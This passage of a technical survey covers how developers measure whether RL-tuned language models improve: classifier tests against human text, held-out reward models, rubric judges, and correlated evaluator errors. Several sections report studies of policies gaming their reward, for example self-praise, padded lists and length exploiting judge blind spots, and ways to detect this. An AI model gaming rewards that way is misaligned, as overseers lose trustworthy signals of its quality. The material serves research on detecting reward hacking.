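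These weights are meaningful only if the classifier is calibrated, so that about 80% of the texts it scores at 0.8 are human. An overconfident classifier exaggerates the log-odds without affecting the AUC. Diefenbacher and colleagues recommend reweighting the generated samples and checking whether they then resemble the real ones. In the earlier bulleted-list example, 90% of policy texts and 50% of human texts contained a list. The correct weights are 0.556 for a text with a list and 5 for one without. Reweighting changes the policy's rate to 0.9 × 0.556, or 50%, which matches the human rate. If the reweighted texts still had too many lists, the classifier's probabilities would be wrong. Passing the check for lists doesn't guarantee that the weights are right for other features or combinations of them.

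### Comparing two checkpoints

Suppose fresh classifiers reach 90% accuracy on the checkpoint before reinforcement learning and 86% on the one after, with 1,000 test texts each time. If the two test sets are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.90 × 0.10/1,000 + 0.86 × 0.14/1,000) ≈ 0.0145.

The 95% interval for the fall is 4 ± 1.96 × 1.45 points, or 1.2 to 6.8 points. The fall is probably real, but it could be quite small.

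Using the same prompts and human texts for both checkpoints usually gives a narrower interval, because the difficulty of a particular prompt or human text largely cancels out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a finding that this kind of paired analysis can be several times more powerful. Suppose the classifiers make 100 errors before and 140 after, and that 60 of these fall on the same items, meaning the same human text or the policy's answer to the same prompt. Then 40 items were wrong only before and 80 only after. The standard error of the difference is

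√(40 + 80 − (80 − 40)²/1,000) / 1,000 ≈ 0.0109,

and the interval narrows to between 1.9 and 6.1 points. With several items per prompt, the developer should instead resample prompts and recalculate the difference each time.

Neither interval accounts for randomness in training the classifiers. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* reports the spread over repeated training runs separately from the test-set error, and the spread can easily be larger. If retraining with a new seed typically moves each accuracy by 1.5 points, the interval for independent test sets widens to between −1.0 and 9.0 points, and the fall could be entirely noise. Averaging five classifiers per checkpoint narrows the interval to between 0.6 and 7.4 points. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore gain more from extra seeds than from extra test texts.

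Even a clear fall in accuracy doesn't prove that the policy has moved closer to human text. The lower bound on the total variation distance drops from 0.80 to 0.72, but the distance itself could have stayed the same while the patterns in the policy's text became harder for this kind of classifier to learn. A larger classifier that scored 96% on both checkpoints would support that explanation. Before claiming progress, it is worth repeating the comparison with a stronger classifier, or at least checking that both classifiers' learning curves have levelled off.

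### Accuracy near 100%

When accuracy is near 100%, it can stay almost constant while the text improves considerably. Bischoff and colleagues fitted two simple models to images of the handwritten digit 1. The better model's digits looked noticeably more like the real ones, but a classifier still distinguished each model's digits from real ones with 100% accuracy.

Small differences add up, which is why this happens so easily. Bischoff and colleagues shifted the average of every feature in a set of data by a quarter of a standard deviation, which is barely visible in any one feature, and found that a classifier separated the two sets more easily as the number of features grew. For independent, normally distributed features, the best possible accuracy follows from a short calculation:

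| Number of features | Best accuracy with every feature shifted by 0.25 standard deviations | Best accuracy after halving every shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0% | 52.5% |
| 100 | 89.4% | 73.4% |
| 400 | 99.4% | 89.4% |
| 1,600 | 100.0% | 99.4% |

With 1,600 independent features, a policy could halve every difference between its text and human text, and accuracy would fall by less than a percentage point, but the average log-odds of human texts would fall from 50 to 12.5. The features of real text are not independent, but a long text has very many of them.

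In principle, log-odds still show progress when accuracy no longer does, but a network that separates its training texts perfectly can keep reducing its loss by scaling up its scores, so its log-odds depend largely on how long it trained. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* recommends two alternatives. The first is to limit the size of the classifier's weights, which makes the gap between its scores for the two sources comparable across checkpoints. The second is to average accuracy over the whole of training (the area under the training curve), so that texts that take longer to tell apart get a lower figure even if accuracy eventually reaches 100% for both checkpoints.

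Another option is to make the task harder by showing the classifier only one paragraph of each story. With less evidence, its accuracy may fall into a range where changes are visible. The developer must then use the same excerpt length for every checkpoint.

Near-perfect accuracy can also come from a single trivial flaw, such as a policy always using curly quotation marks when the human references have straight ones. When *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* tested image generators on raw pixels, every classifier was nearly always right, however good the pictures looked, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern. The researchers then gave the classifiers features from a network trained on natural photographs, and the scores differed between generators. They suggest using the resulting rankings to decide when to stop training, but a classifier used that way is no longer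 held out.

### What the classifier relies on

To interpret a high accuracy, a developer needs to know which differences produced it. Length is a sensible place to start, since policies can write longer answers than their teachers, as Chi and colleagues' policy did. A developer can first train a classifier on token counts alone. They can then group the texts into narrow length bands, keep equal numbers of human and policy texts in each band, and retrain the full classifier on the remaining texts. If accuracy falls from 85% to 60%, length and features correlated with it account for most of the original result.

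Matching texts by length keeps mostly the policy's shorter texts and the longer human ones, which may be unusual in other ways. Cutting every text to its first 200 tokens avoids this problem but leaves some trace of length, because a 2,000-word story will probably open more slowly than a 500-word one.

Formatting and vocabulary need the same treatment. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) did this for classifiers that tell several chat models apart, and its results show how much survives the removal of obvious clues:

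| What the classifier could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Words in order, without punctuation, markdown or extra spaces | 95.1% |
| The same words in random order | 88.9% |
| Frequencies of single words and word pairs, in a linear classifier | 85.5% |

Shuffling the letters as well greatly reduced accuracy. The models differed mainly in their choice of words, including very common ones. Claude used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less than the others. These classifiers compared models with one another, so the figures don't predict how well a classifier would separate a tuned policy's text from human text. But the same series of restricted classifiers would show whether a policy's remaining differences lie in its formatting, its vocabulary or the way it puts sentences together.

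After removing a clue from the texts, the developer has to retrain the classifier. Otherwise its accuracy may fall just because it has never seen texts with that clue removed. If the policy's texts are longer and also contain more bulleted lists, removing either clue may leave accuracy unchanged because the classifier can still use the other. A developer who tested each removal separately would wrongly conclude that neither clue mattered. The developer can avoid this mistake by removing both clues together or by training a classifier on each clue alone.

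Reading the texts that the classifier labels most confidently can reveal differences that nobody thought to test. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* did this with generated photographs and found that the images the classifier most confidently labeled fake looked worse than those it labeled real with low confidence. For a policy, a developer might read the 30 policy texts with the lowest scores beside the 30 human texts with the highest. Anyone who looks for a pattern in 60 texts will find one, so the next step is to count the suspected feature in texts that the developer hasn't read and that weren't used to train or test the classifier. If the policy opens 40% of its stories with the weather and people open 5% that way, the difference is real, and classifying by that feature alone gives an accuracy of 67.5%.

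A fresh classifier's accuracy depends on how often a difference occurs, not on how much harm it does. If a policy writes excellent stories in British spelling and the references are American, a classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly, though the spelling harms no reader. For a policy that matches human writing except that one story in a hundred collapses into gibberish, the best possible accuracy is only 50.5%. Someone therefore still has to decide which of the differences a classifier can find should be removed from the policy.

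### Stories under a second judge

Developers make a similar decision when they choose what the discriminator reads during training. The most detailed example is Damani and colleagues' story-writing experiment, which used a method they call verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning (VARL). They collected writing prompts with human stories from Reddit, 25,000 for training and 200 for testing, and first trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to imitate the human stories. During reinforcement learning, the model received the discriminator's score as its reward only if the training judge, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, preferred its story to the human one.

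The discriminator that read whole stories relied on their length, and it made the policy's story length swing up and down. This may have happened because the policy overshot the human length, the updated discriminator began to reward the opposite, and the policy overshot again. The policy also won fewer of the training judge's comparisons.

Gemini wrote the descriptions that replaced the full stories, using at most three sentences under each of five headings: plot and structure, characters, coherence, style, and engagement and originality. With these descriptions, training became steadier and the judge's reward rose. But they contain opinions as well as facts, because Gemini was instructed to assess how original and how moving each story is. The discriminator was therefore comparing Gemini's impressions of the stories, and Gemini was also the training judge.

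Damani and colleagues told GPT-5.5, the judge in the final evaluation, not to reward length, description or polish for its own sake. GPT-5.5 also labelled 200 stories on 15 features, such as genre, tone, pacing and type of ending. The researchers calculated two more measures from these labels. Entropy is higher when a policy spreads its stories over more of the available labels. The distance from human stories is the total variation distance between the labels of the policy's stories and those of the human stories, averaged over the features.

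The three measures ranked the methods differently. With GPT-5.5 as the judge, VARL raised the win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. A policy rewarded only by the training judge did slightly better, but it had the lowest entropy and the greatest distance from human stories. A policy rewarded only by the discriminator stayed close to human stories but barely improved its win rate. Imitation alone lowered the win rate and increased the distance. Its stories resembled human ones sentence by sentence but lost coherence and fell into repetitive loops.

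With 200 test stories, the standard error on a win rate of 22% is about 3 points, so the judge-only policy's small lead over VARL could well be chance. Its stylistic drift is much harder to dismiss as chance. The policy uses an ominous tone so often that a classifier could be right at least 70% of the time from tone alone. GPT-5.5 also labelled about 30% of the policy's stories as overwritten, and almost none of any other method's. Yet GPT-5.5 gave this policy its highest win rate, although its instructions told it to penalise overwriting.

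The measured distances need a baseline because two random sets of 200 stories from the same source will differ in their labels by chance. For a feature with ten equally common labels, the average distance between two such sets is about 0.12. This inflates every method's distance by a similar amount, so it matters little for the ranking. But without a comparison between two sets of human stories, it is hard to tell how close VARL came to matching people.

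Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the imitation-trained model did not work as well as using the discriminator. Damani and colleagues tried three penalty strengths on the judge-only policy. The strongest kept the policy's stories somewhat more human-like but reduced the gain in win rate, and the stories were still farther from the human ones than VARL's. The researchers suggest that the penalty falls short because it acts on individual tokens, whereas tone and structure are properties of the whole story.

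VARL's stated aim was to match broad narrative attributes, not surface detail. A fresh classifier trained on descriptions of new stories, preferably descriptions written by a model other than Gemini, would therefore test it more fairly than one trained on the full stories. High accuracy on the descriptions would mean that the policy had not matched those attributes. If a classifier trained on the full stories was accurate only until their lengths were matched, its accuracy would show only that the policy's stories were the wrong length.

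## Held-out reward models and judges

Measuring quality rather than resemblance requires a *reference score* from an evaluator that is stronger than the one used in training, or at least more independent of it. Human raters would be the natural choice, but estimating a small change in quality at every checkpoint takes very many ratings.

### A reward model in place of human raters

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* avoided this cost by using a *gold reward model* with 6 billion parameters in place of people. The researchers used it to score pairs of responses, labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimised a policy against a proxy. In this artificial setting, the gold model's score was the true reward, so they could easily measure it throughout a run.

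They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty. The other was *best-of-n sampling*, in which the policy writes n responses to a prompt and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights alone, but the chosen responses still differ from what the policy would normally write. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one. For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. Measured from its starting level, the gold score followed

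best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The researchers fitted α and β to each set of runs. Roughly, α measures how much true reward the proxy brings at first, and β measures how quickly the proxy becomes misleading.

In both formulas, the gold score rises, peaks and then falls. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = α/(2β) for best-of-n and d = e^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning. The whole gain is gone at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning. The proxy score kept rising roughly in proportion to d, so the peak was not visible in the training reward. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data for n up to 1,000, and it still fit when they extended n to 60,000.

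A gap between proxy and gold scores doesn't need any clever exploitation. Suppose the proxy's score is the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then partly means choosing lucky noise, and the expected true gain is only

Var(reward) / (Var(reward) + Var(noise))

of the proxy's gain. If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent improvement is real. The gap widens for as long as optimisation continues, but the true reward never falls. A falling gold score therefore needs another explanation. The researchers mainly blame the policy's move towards text unlike anything in the proxy's training data, where the proxy has to extrapolate.

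Larger proxies and more preference data both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance, which also matters when training a held-out reward model. A KL penalty didn't improve the gold score at a given KL distance. It had an effect like early stopping, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

The main limitation is that the experiment uses a gold model in place of human labellers. If human labellers reward answers that merely look right, a reward model trained on their labels learns that preference, and this experiment cannot measure the resulting damage.

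### How much optimisation the data supports

The 2022 experiments found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of those responses suits any given prompt. They prove that a policy that learns from M comparisons and stays within a KL budget of K can gain at most

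σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K in this formula limits how selective the policy can be. The other term is there because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, and the policy has no information about the rest. The best of 2M normal draws grows only as the square root of log M.

More data therefore raises the ceiling, but slowly. If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by 37%. The KL budget the data can support grows by about 2.3 for each tenfold increase in comparisons, so in best-of-n, ten times the comparisons support roughly ten times as many candidates. Optimising beyond that budget adds no true reward in the model, and in practice it risks exploiting the proxy's errors.

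To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They recorded the highest gold score that each proxy reached with up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. The test could not rule out log M without the square root, which explained 99.0%. When they added noise that reversed about a third of the labels, the square root of log M explained 94.7% to 96.3%, depending on the proxy and method.

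This work adds to the earlier curves without overturning them. The formula gives an upper limit on the gain but doesn't predict how fast quality falls after the peak. Aouad and colleagues tested only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled responses, without human labels or a policy trained by reinforcement learning. In the 2022 experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain, so a developer can't use Aouad and colleagues' results to set the KL limit for a training run.

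### Three fresh reward models

Outside such experiments there is no gold model, but a developer can train a fresh reward model and compare its scores with the in-loop model's. The problems this comparison can detect depend on what the two models have in common.

Suppose the initial policy ends one answer in 1,000 with "I hope this helps!" A set of 20,000 comparisons contains 40,000 answers, so about 40 end this way. People don't care about the phrase, but by chance they preferred the answer containing it in 26 of those 40 comparisons. The reward model learns to favour the phrase, and after some RL training 60% of the policy's answers end with it.

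A reward model trained on the same comparisons with a new seed learns from the same 26 lucky wins, so it will probably favour the phrase too. Agreement between these two models shows only that the policy isn't exploiting an accident of one training run, such as the order of the examples.

In a disjoint set of 20,000 comparisons, the phrase would win about 20 times out of 40, give or take 3, so it would probably have little effect on the scores of a reward model trained on that set. Bai and colleagues ran a test of this kind by splitting their preference data, as Lambert describes. However, the policy may start doing something that neither set contains, such as ending with the phrase three times in a row. Both models then have to extrapolate, and two models with the same design may well do so in the same way.

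New human labels on the current policy's outputs solve that problem. If 60% of answers contain the phrase, 48% of random pairs contain it in only one answer, so 5,000 new comparisons include about 2,400 such pairs. This is enough to estimate people's preference to within about a percentage point. If the policy writes the triple endings, the new comparisons include those too.

| Cause of the in-loop model's error | Same data, new seed | Disjoint preferences | New labels on current outputs |
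|---|---|---|---|
| Accident of one training run | Detects | Detects | Detects |
| Chance pattern in the comparisons | Misses | Detects | Detects |
| Text unlike the preference data | Sometimes detects | Sometimes detects | Detects |
| Bias shared by the labellers | Misses | Misses | Misses, unless the labellers or their instructions change |

The table assumes enough data and a sufficiently capable model. With new labels, a developer may not need to train a reward model, because people can compare the current policy's answers directly with those from an earlier checkpoint. The developer may also want to use the new labels to retrain the in-loop model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* estimates that dividing a run into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add βd log k to the final gold score, if α and β stay constant and the distances covered in each round add up.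 A developer who retrains the model has to set some labels aside for the held-out check.

### Measures of decoupling

A reward model's zero point is arbitrary, like a pairwise discriminator's, so the developer needs to put two reward models' scores on the same scale before comparing them. In the 2022 experiments, each model's scores were shifted so that the initial policy averaged zero. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation on the initial policy's responses makes the units comparable too. Judges that check the same list of criteria already share a scale.

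Let P(t) be the average training reward at step t, and R(t) the average reference score on the same responses. The simplest measure is the gap,

G(t) = P(t) − R(t).

Its growth from the baseline is G(t) − G(0). A third measure is the difference between the steps at which P and R peak.

A constant gap between two judges may only reflect a difference in strictness. If a lenient judge marks 14 of 20 criteria as met at the start of training and 17 at the end, while a strict one marks 11 and then 14, the gap stays at three criteria and both scores show the policy improving by three.

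Growth in the gap is better evidence, but it can also occur without reward hacking. Suppose a response really satisfies a fraction q of the criteria, and a judge misses a fraction m of those while wrongly crediting a fraction f of the others. Its score is

q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f.

Suppose the training judge is perfect and the reference judge misses 20% of satisfied criteria. If the share of criteria the policy satisfies, q, rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the gap between the judges' scores doubles from 6 points to 12. The gap grows only because the policy has improved, which leaves more satisfied criteria for the reference judge to miss.

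However, fixed error rates can't make the two scores move in opposite directions as long as m + f is below 1 for each judge, because both scores then rise with q. If the training reward rises while the reference score falls by more than sampling noise can explain, at least one judge's error rates must have changed. The training judge's are more likely to have changed, because the policy has been optimising against it, but the new text may also be harder for the reference judge to score.

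### Injecting a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, express the same idea by splitting a judge's score into three parts:

score = quality + bias + noise.

Reward hacking occurs when average bias rises during training while average quality stays flat or falls. In an ordinary run, nobody can observe bias and quality separately.

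Wang and colleagues therefore deliberately added a bias to the reward. One judge scored each response against a *rubric*, a list of grading criteria written for the prompt. A second judge checked for an irrelevant feature, such as self-praise, and added 0.5 to the reward if the response contained it. On average, the total reward exceeds the first judge's score by half the share of responses with the feature, so a gap of 0.4 means that 80% of responses have it.

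A flawed judge doesn't guarantee reward hacking within a given run. One study tuned a 4-billion-parameter model in eight settings, using four judge biases on each of two datasets. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of them. In the other two, it may have produced the rewarded feature too rarely by chance to discover the bonus.

To date the start of the hacking, they required both a large gap and a high share of the feature among high-scoring responses. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common result. On an instruction-following dataset, this put the start at step 116 for a bias towards particular words, 301 for a fixed format and 478 for self-praise. These dates are approximate, since the one for the format bias ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds.

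The order fits another of their measurements. In the first 60 steps, the favoured words were slightly more common in good answers than in bad ones, whereas self-praise was much more common in bad answers. Ordinary training on quality would therefore have made the favoured words more frequent and helped the policy find the bonus. Three biases on one dataset are too few to establish a rule, but the explanation is plausible.

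The choice of baseline also matters. On HealthBench, the untuned model scored 42.8 and a policy trained without the added bias scored 47.4. Policies that exploited the word and tone biases scored 44.4 and 43.2. Both beat the untuned model, so comparing them only with that model would have missed how much the bias lowered their scores. Only the self-praising policy, at 36.1, scored below the untuned model.

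Wang and colleagues use the first judge as their measure of quality, but it is also a language model with unknown biases. Their decomposition assumes that quality and bias are additive, which may not hold if, for example, a judge overlooks factual errors only in confident answers.

### Two judges throughout a run

A judge for routine use has to detect biases that nobody planted. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose scoring the policy every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from a different model family. They trained on medical and scientific questions, with GPT-4o mini as the training judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the reference. The reference judge costs about 20 times as much per token, so they used it only for the periodic checks. They ran these checks on other benchmarks, with prompts and rubrics the policy hadn't trained on.

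They track four quantities:

- the reference judge's score, as the best available estimate of quality;
- the gap between the training judge's score and the reference score;
- the *overclaim fraction*, which is the share of criteria that the training judge accepts and the reference judge rejects;
- the training reward on the original task, under the full rubric.

The last one guards against a false success, because a change that only slows training would also delay reward hacking, but it would show up as a lower training reward.

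For an 8-billion-parameter policy on medical questions, the reference score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to as much as 44 points. On scientific questions, the reference score fell by 21.5 points from its peak by step 600.

Yang and colleagues rely on the two curves moving apart, not on the size of the gap, and they acknowledge that the reference judge's errors could still be changing with the policy. The policy's text provides some independent support. Late in training, that text consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every scientific answer reached the length limit.

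The gap alone can understate the judges' disagreement, because it subtracts the criteria that only the reference judge accepts from the overclaims. The effect was small in this case. At step 600, the training judge overclaimed 41.5% of the medical criteria, and only 2.5% were accepted by the reference judge alone.

As a remedy, Yang and colleagues randomly leave out 30% to 50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step, so that no single trick is always rewarded. Leaving out about half raised the 8-billion-parameter policy's reference score, averaged over steps 400 to 600, from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. Peak scores barely changed, so the method mostly slowed the decline.

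The medical gains are uncertain. Yang and colleagues ran almost every setting only once, but they ran the method twice for a 4-billion-parameter policy on medical questions. One run averaged 26.2%, three points above training without the method, and the other averaged 23.1%, slightly below it. The difference between the two runs is as large as the biggest medical gain they report. The seven-point gain in science is harder to attribute to chance, but it also comes from single runs.

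### A weak and a strong training judge

A better training judge should leave the policy less to exploit. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO against either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. The reward was the weighted share of rubric criteria that the judge accepted. A reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses on the same criteria.

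Their main measure, the *exploitation rate*, concerns what the policy has just learned. It takes the criteria that the training judge credits at the current checkpoint but didn't credit at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits that all three panel judges reject. With w as a criterion's weight, N equal to 1 for a new credit and J equal to 1 for a unanimous rejection,

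exploitation rate = Σ wNJ / Σ wN.

A criterion that even one panel judge accepts doesn't count as exploited, so Mahmoud and colleagues consider the rate a conservative estimate. They calculated it on 300 test prompts in each domain:

| Domain | Training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Weak | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
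| Science | Weak | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine | Strong | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | Strong | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The weak judge agreed with the panel on 82.9% of medical criteria when grading the untuned policy, but the panel rejected 39% of the first new credits the judge gave during training and 65% of the last. A judge's accuracy on ordinary text is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on text that training has just changed. Larger policies didn't help, since with 14 or 32 billion parameters the rejection rate on medical criteria again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

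The exploitation rate can rise even if the policy isn't exploiting more criteria. If 40 of 100 new credits are false at first and 40 of 60 are false later, the rate rises from 40% to 67% although the number of false credits hasn't changed. The rate should therefore be read alongside the reference score, which stopped improving under the weak judge. In medicine, the score rose from 0.246 to 0.379, then slipped to 0.360 by step 450.

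The peak can also be hard to locate. The medical reference score was 0.3789 at step 250 and 0.3792 at step 350. That difference is too small to show which checkpoint was better, so a developer should report the peak as a range of steps.

The weak and strong judges made much the same kinds of mistakes. In 36.0% of 53,447 exploited criteria, the judge credited a response that met only part of a compound requirement. In 34.6%, it credited something the response had only implied or left unsupported, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or the general topic in place of the specific claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong judge, in nearly the same proportions.

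Mahmoud and colleagues tested their policies outside the training data on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. They report this as a loss of 25% of the gain, but the scores they list give 19%. They also say the policy trained with the strong judge kept improving to the end, but its listed scores level off, peaking at 0.319 at step 350 and ending at 0.316. The two judges still led to different results, though each policy was trained only once.

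The panel's members have also been compared with medical and scientific experts, on about 3,200 criteria in each domain. Their agreement with the experts ranged from 79.4 to 81.3 on macro-F1, which weights passes and failures equally. The weak training judge scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, but the strong one scored 80.2 and 80.1, about as well as the panel. It is therefore hard to know how often the panel is wrong when it rejects the strong judge's new credits, as it does for 15% to 28% of them. Another limitation is that the experts graded answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from a policy trained to satisfy a judge.

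### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Three frontier models are expensive to run at every checkpoint, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tried a diagnostic that needs no judge at all. They put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sampled ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculated how probable the same policy found each answer with the rubric in view and without it. The *self-internalization gap* is the average difference per token:

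Δ = mean(log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it).

This value is negative on average and approaches zero as the policy's ordinary answers become more like those it writes when given the rubric. The comparison is useful because the policy writes much better answers with the rubric. In the medical run with the weak judge, those answers averaged 0.81 on the panel's score, while ordinary answers never exceeded 0.38.

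In each of the four main runs, Δ correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, both Δ and the panel's score levelled off or reversed in mid-training while the training reward kept rising. Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, so it might help in deciding when to stop training.

Stopping at that peak would have gained little in the medical runs with the weak judge. Across the three policy sizes, choosing the checkpoint with the highest training reward gave up 0.45% to 1.81% of the panel's score, compared with at most 0.13% when choosing by Δ. The high correlations are also less impressive than they look, because any two measures that rise early and then flatten will correlate strongly. Δ measures only whether the policy has learned to write as if it had the rubric, so it can't detect a fault in the rubric.

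### Good scores on an incomplete rubric

The panel's judges graded the same criteria as the training judge, so they missed the same problems. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore had the three panel models compare answers without a rubric. They used the medical policy trained with the strong judge, a policy whose training reward and panel score had stayed close. The judges preferred the tuned policy to the untuned model on 85.8% of prompts with the rubric, but preferred the untuned model on 78.4% without it.

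The judges also rated several qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Untuned model | Tuned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics are a likely cause of the decline. About 90% of their weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style feature, and less than 9% rewarded accuracy or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong. The policy's answers nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and contained more incorrect claims. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't retrain with a more balanced rubric, so they can't be certain that the imbalance caused the decline.

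A stronger training judge reduced the damage but did not eliminate it. Training against the weak judge lowered the overall rating given by GPT-5.4 by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science, while training against the strong judge lowered it by 0.95 and 0.31. Measures that compare two judges on the same rubric would not show the remaining loss. Detecting it requires an evaluator with both different instructions and different weights, and even that may fail, since policies have received undeserved high scores from judges that reason at length before scoring.

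The judges without a rubric were not neutral either, because they were instructed to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That is bound to count against a policy that writes long lists. On HealthBench prompts, where the same policy's answers grew by only about 70%, its overall rating fell by just 0.24 points. Of the 718 prompts where both kinds of judging produced a majority winner, the judges without a rubric preferred the untuned model on 57%. The policy probably did get worse, but how much worse depends on what people ask it and how much they mind long answers.

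## Errors that evaluators share

A held-out evaluator can expose an error in the training reward only if it doesn't make the same error. The panel of three frontier models, for example, graded against the training rubric and so missed the problems that the rubric left out.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are good. The training judge and the held-out judge each accept every good answer and, by mistake, 20% of the bad ones, so both accept 60% overall. During training, the policy learns to write only those bad answers that fool the training judge, but no more of its answers are good. The training judge now accepts 100%. The held-out judge's figure depends on how closely its errors follow the training judge's:

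| | Independent errors | Correlated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Bad answers that fool both judges before training | 4% | 16% |
| Held-out judge's error rate on bad answers that fool the training judge | 20% | 80% |
| Held-out acceptance rate before training | 60% | 60% |
| Held-out acceptance rate after training | 60% | 90% |
| Good answers, before and after | 50% | 50% |

When the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.75, the held-out judge shows a gain of 30 points even though nothing has improved. The correlated judges also agree more often before training, on 96% of answers compared with 84%. A developer could easily take that agreement as a sign that both judges are reliable.

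Evaluators can learn the same errors from shared pretraining text, preference data or rubrics. Even judges from different developers may all give higher scores to long or confident-sounding answers if the people who rated their training data preferred them.

### Reward models from different seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much of the shared error comes from pretraining. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each model five times with different seeds, producing 25 reward models per task and size. These performed almost equally well on ordinary validation data. For summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

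Eisenstein and colleagues found that reward models disagreed much more about the responses that one of them had scored highest than about other responses. Reward models from the same pretraining run as that one gave those responses higher scores than reward models from other runs did. When two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 summaries, their top-scoring summaries differed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning reduced agreement further, particularly with a weak KL penalty. A held-out reward model that shares its pretrained backbone with the in-loop one will therefore tend to give scores that are too high. Eisenstein and colleagues note that this applies to an earlier experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split their preference data in half to train two reward models. Both models came from the same pretraining data, so the gap between their scores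 may understate the reward hacking.

Combining five reward models into an *ensemble* improved the summaries, and more so when the models' pretraining differed. Summaries chosen by the average of five models with different pretraining beat the original policy's summaries 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for five models from one pretraining run and 85.3% for a single model. But these win rates came from a larger T5 model trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so the researchers also used PaLM 2, which had not trained on that data. The ensembles also did better under PaLM 2, but its evaluations revealed more reward hacking in the reinforcement-learning runs, where win rates fell as the policies moved farther from their starting point.

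Some hacks earned high scores from every reward model in an ensemble. In one preference dataset, about 8% of both preferred and rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists, whether it was trained against the ensemble or against any one of three individual members. On another task, training against the ensemble doubled the length of the summaries. Averaging cancels errors that differ between reward models but not errors they share. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy's text had become so unlike the preference data that all the models extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

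Later work has largely tried to reduce the computation that ensembles need. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that share one backbone and differ only in their heads, and others that give each member its own small set of extra weights (LoRA), which worked better against reward hacking. Both kinds share one pretrained model, so they lose the diversity that Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful, which comes from pretraining each member separately. Their T5 models had at most 3 billion parameters, so the exact win rates may not carry over to current models.

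Disagreement among the reward models in an ensemble can also help detect reward hacking. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, tested this method on 1,200 examples that people had labelled as reward hacking or not. It had an F1 score of 0.687, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of hacks detected. A detector that used only length scored 0.534. Disagreement is a useful signal, but it can't reveal a hack that all the reward models score highly.

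### A judge trained on another judge's reasoning

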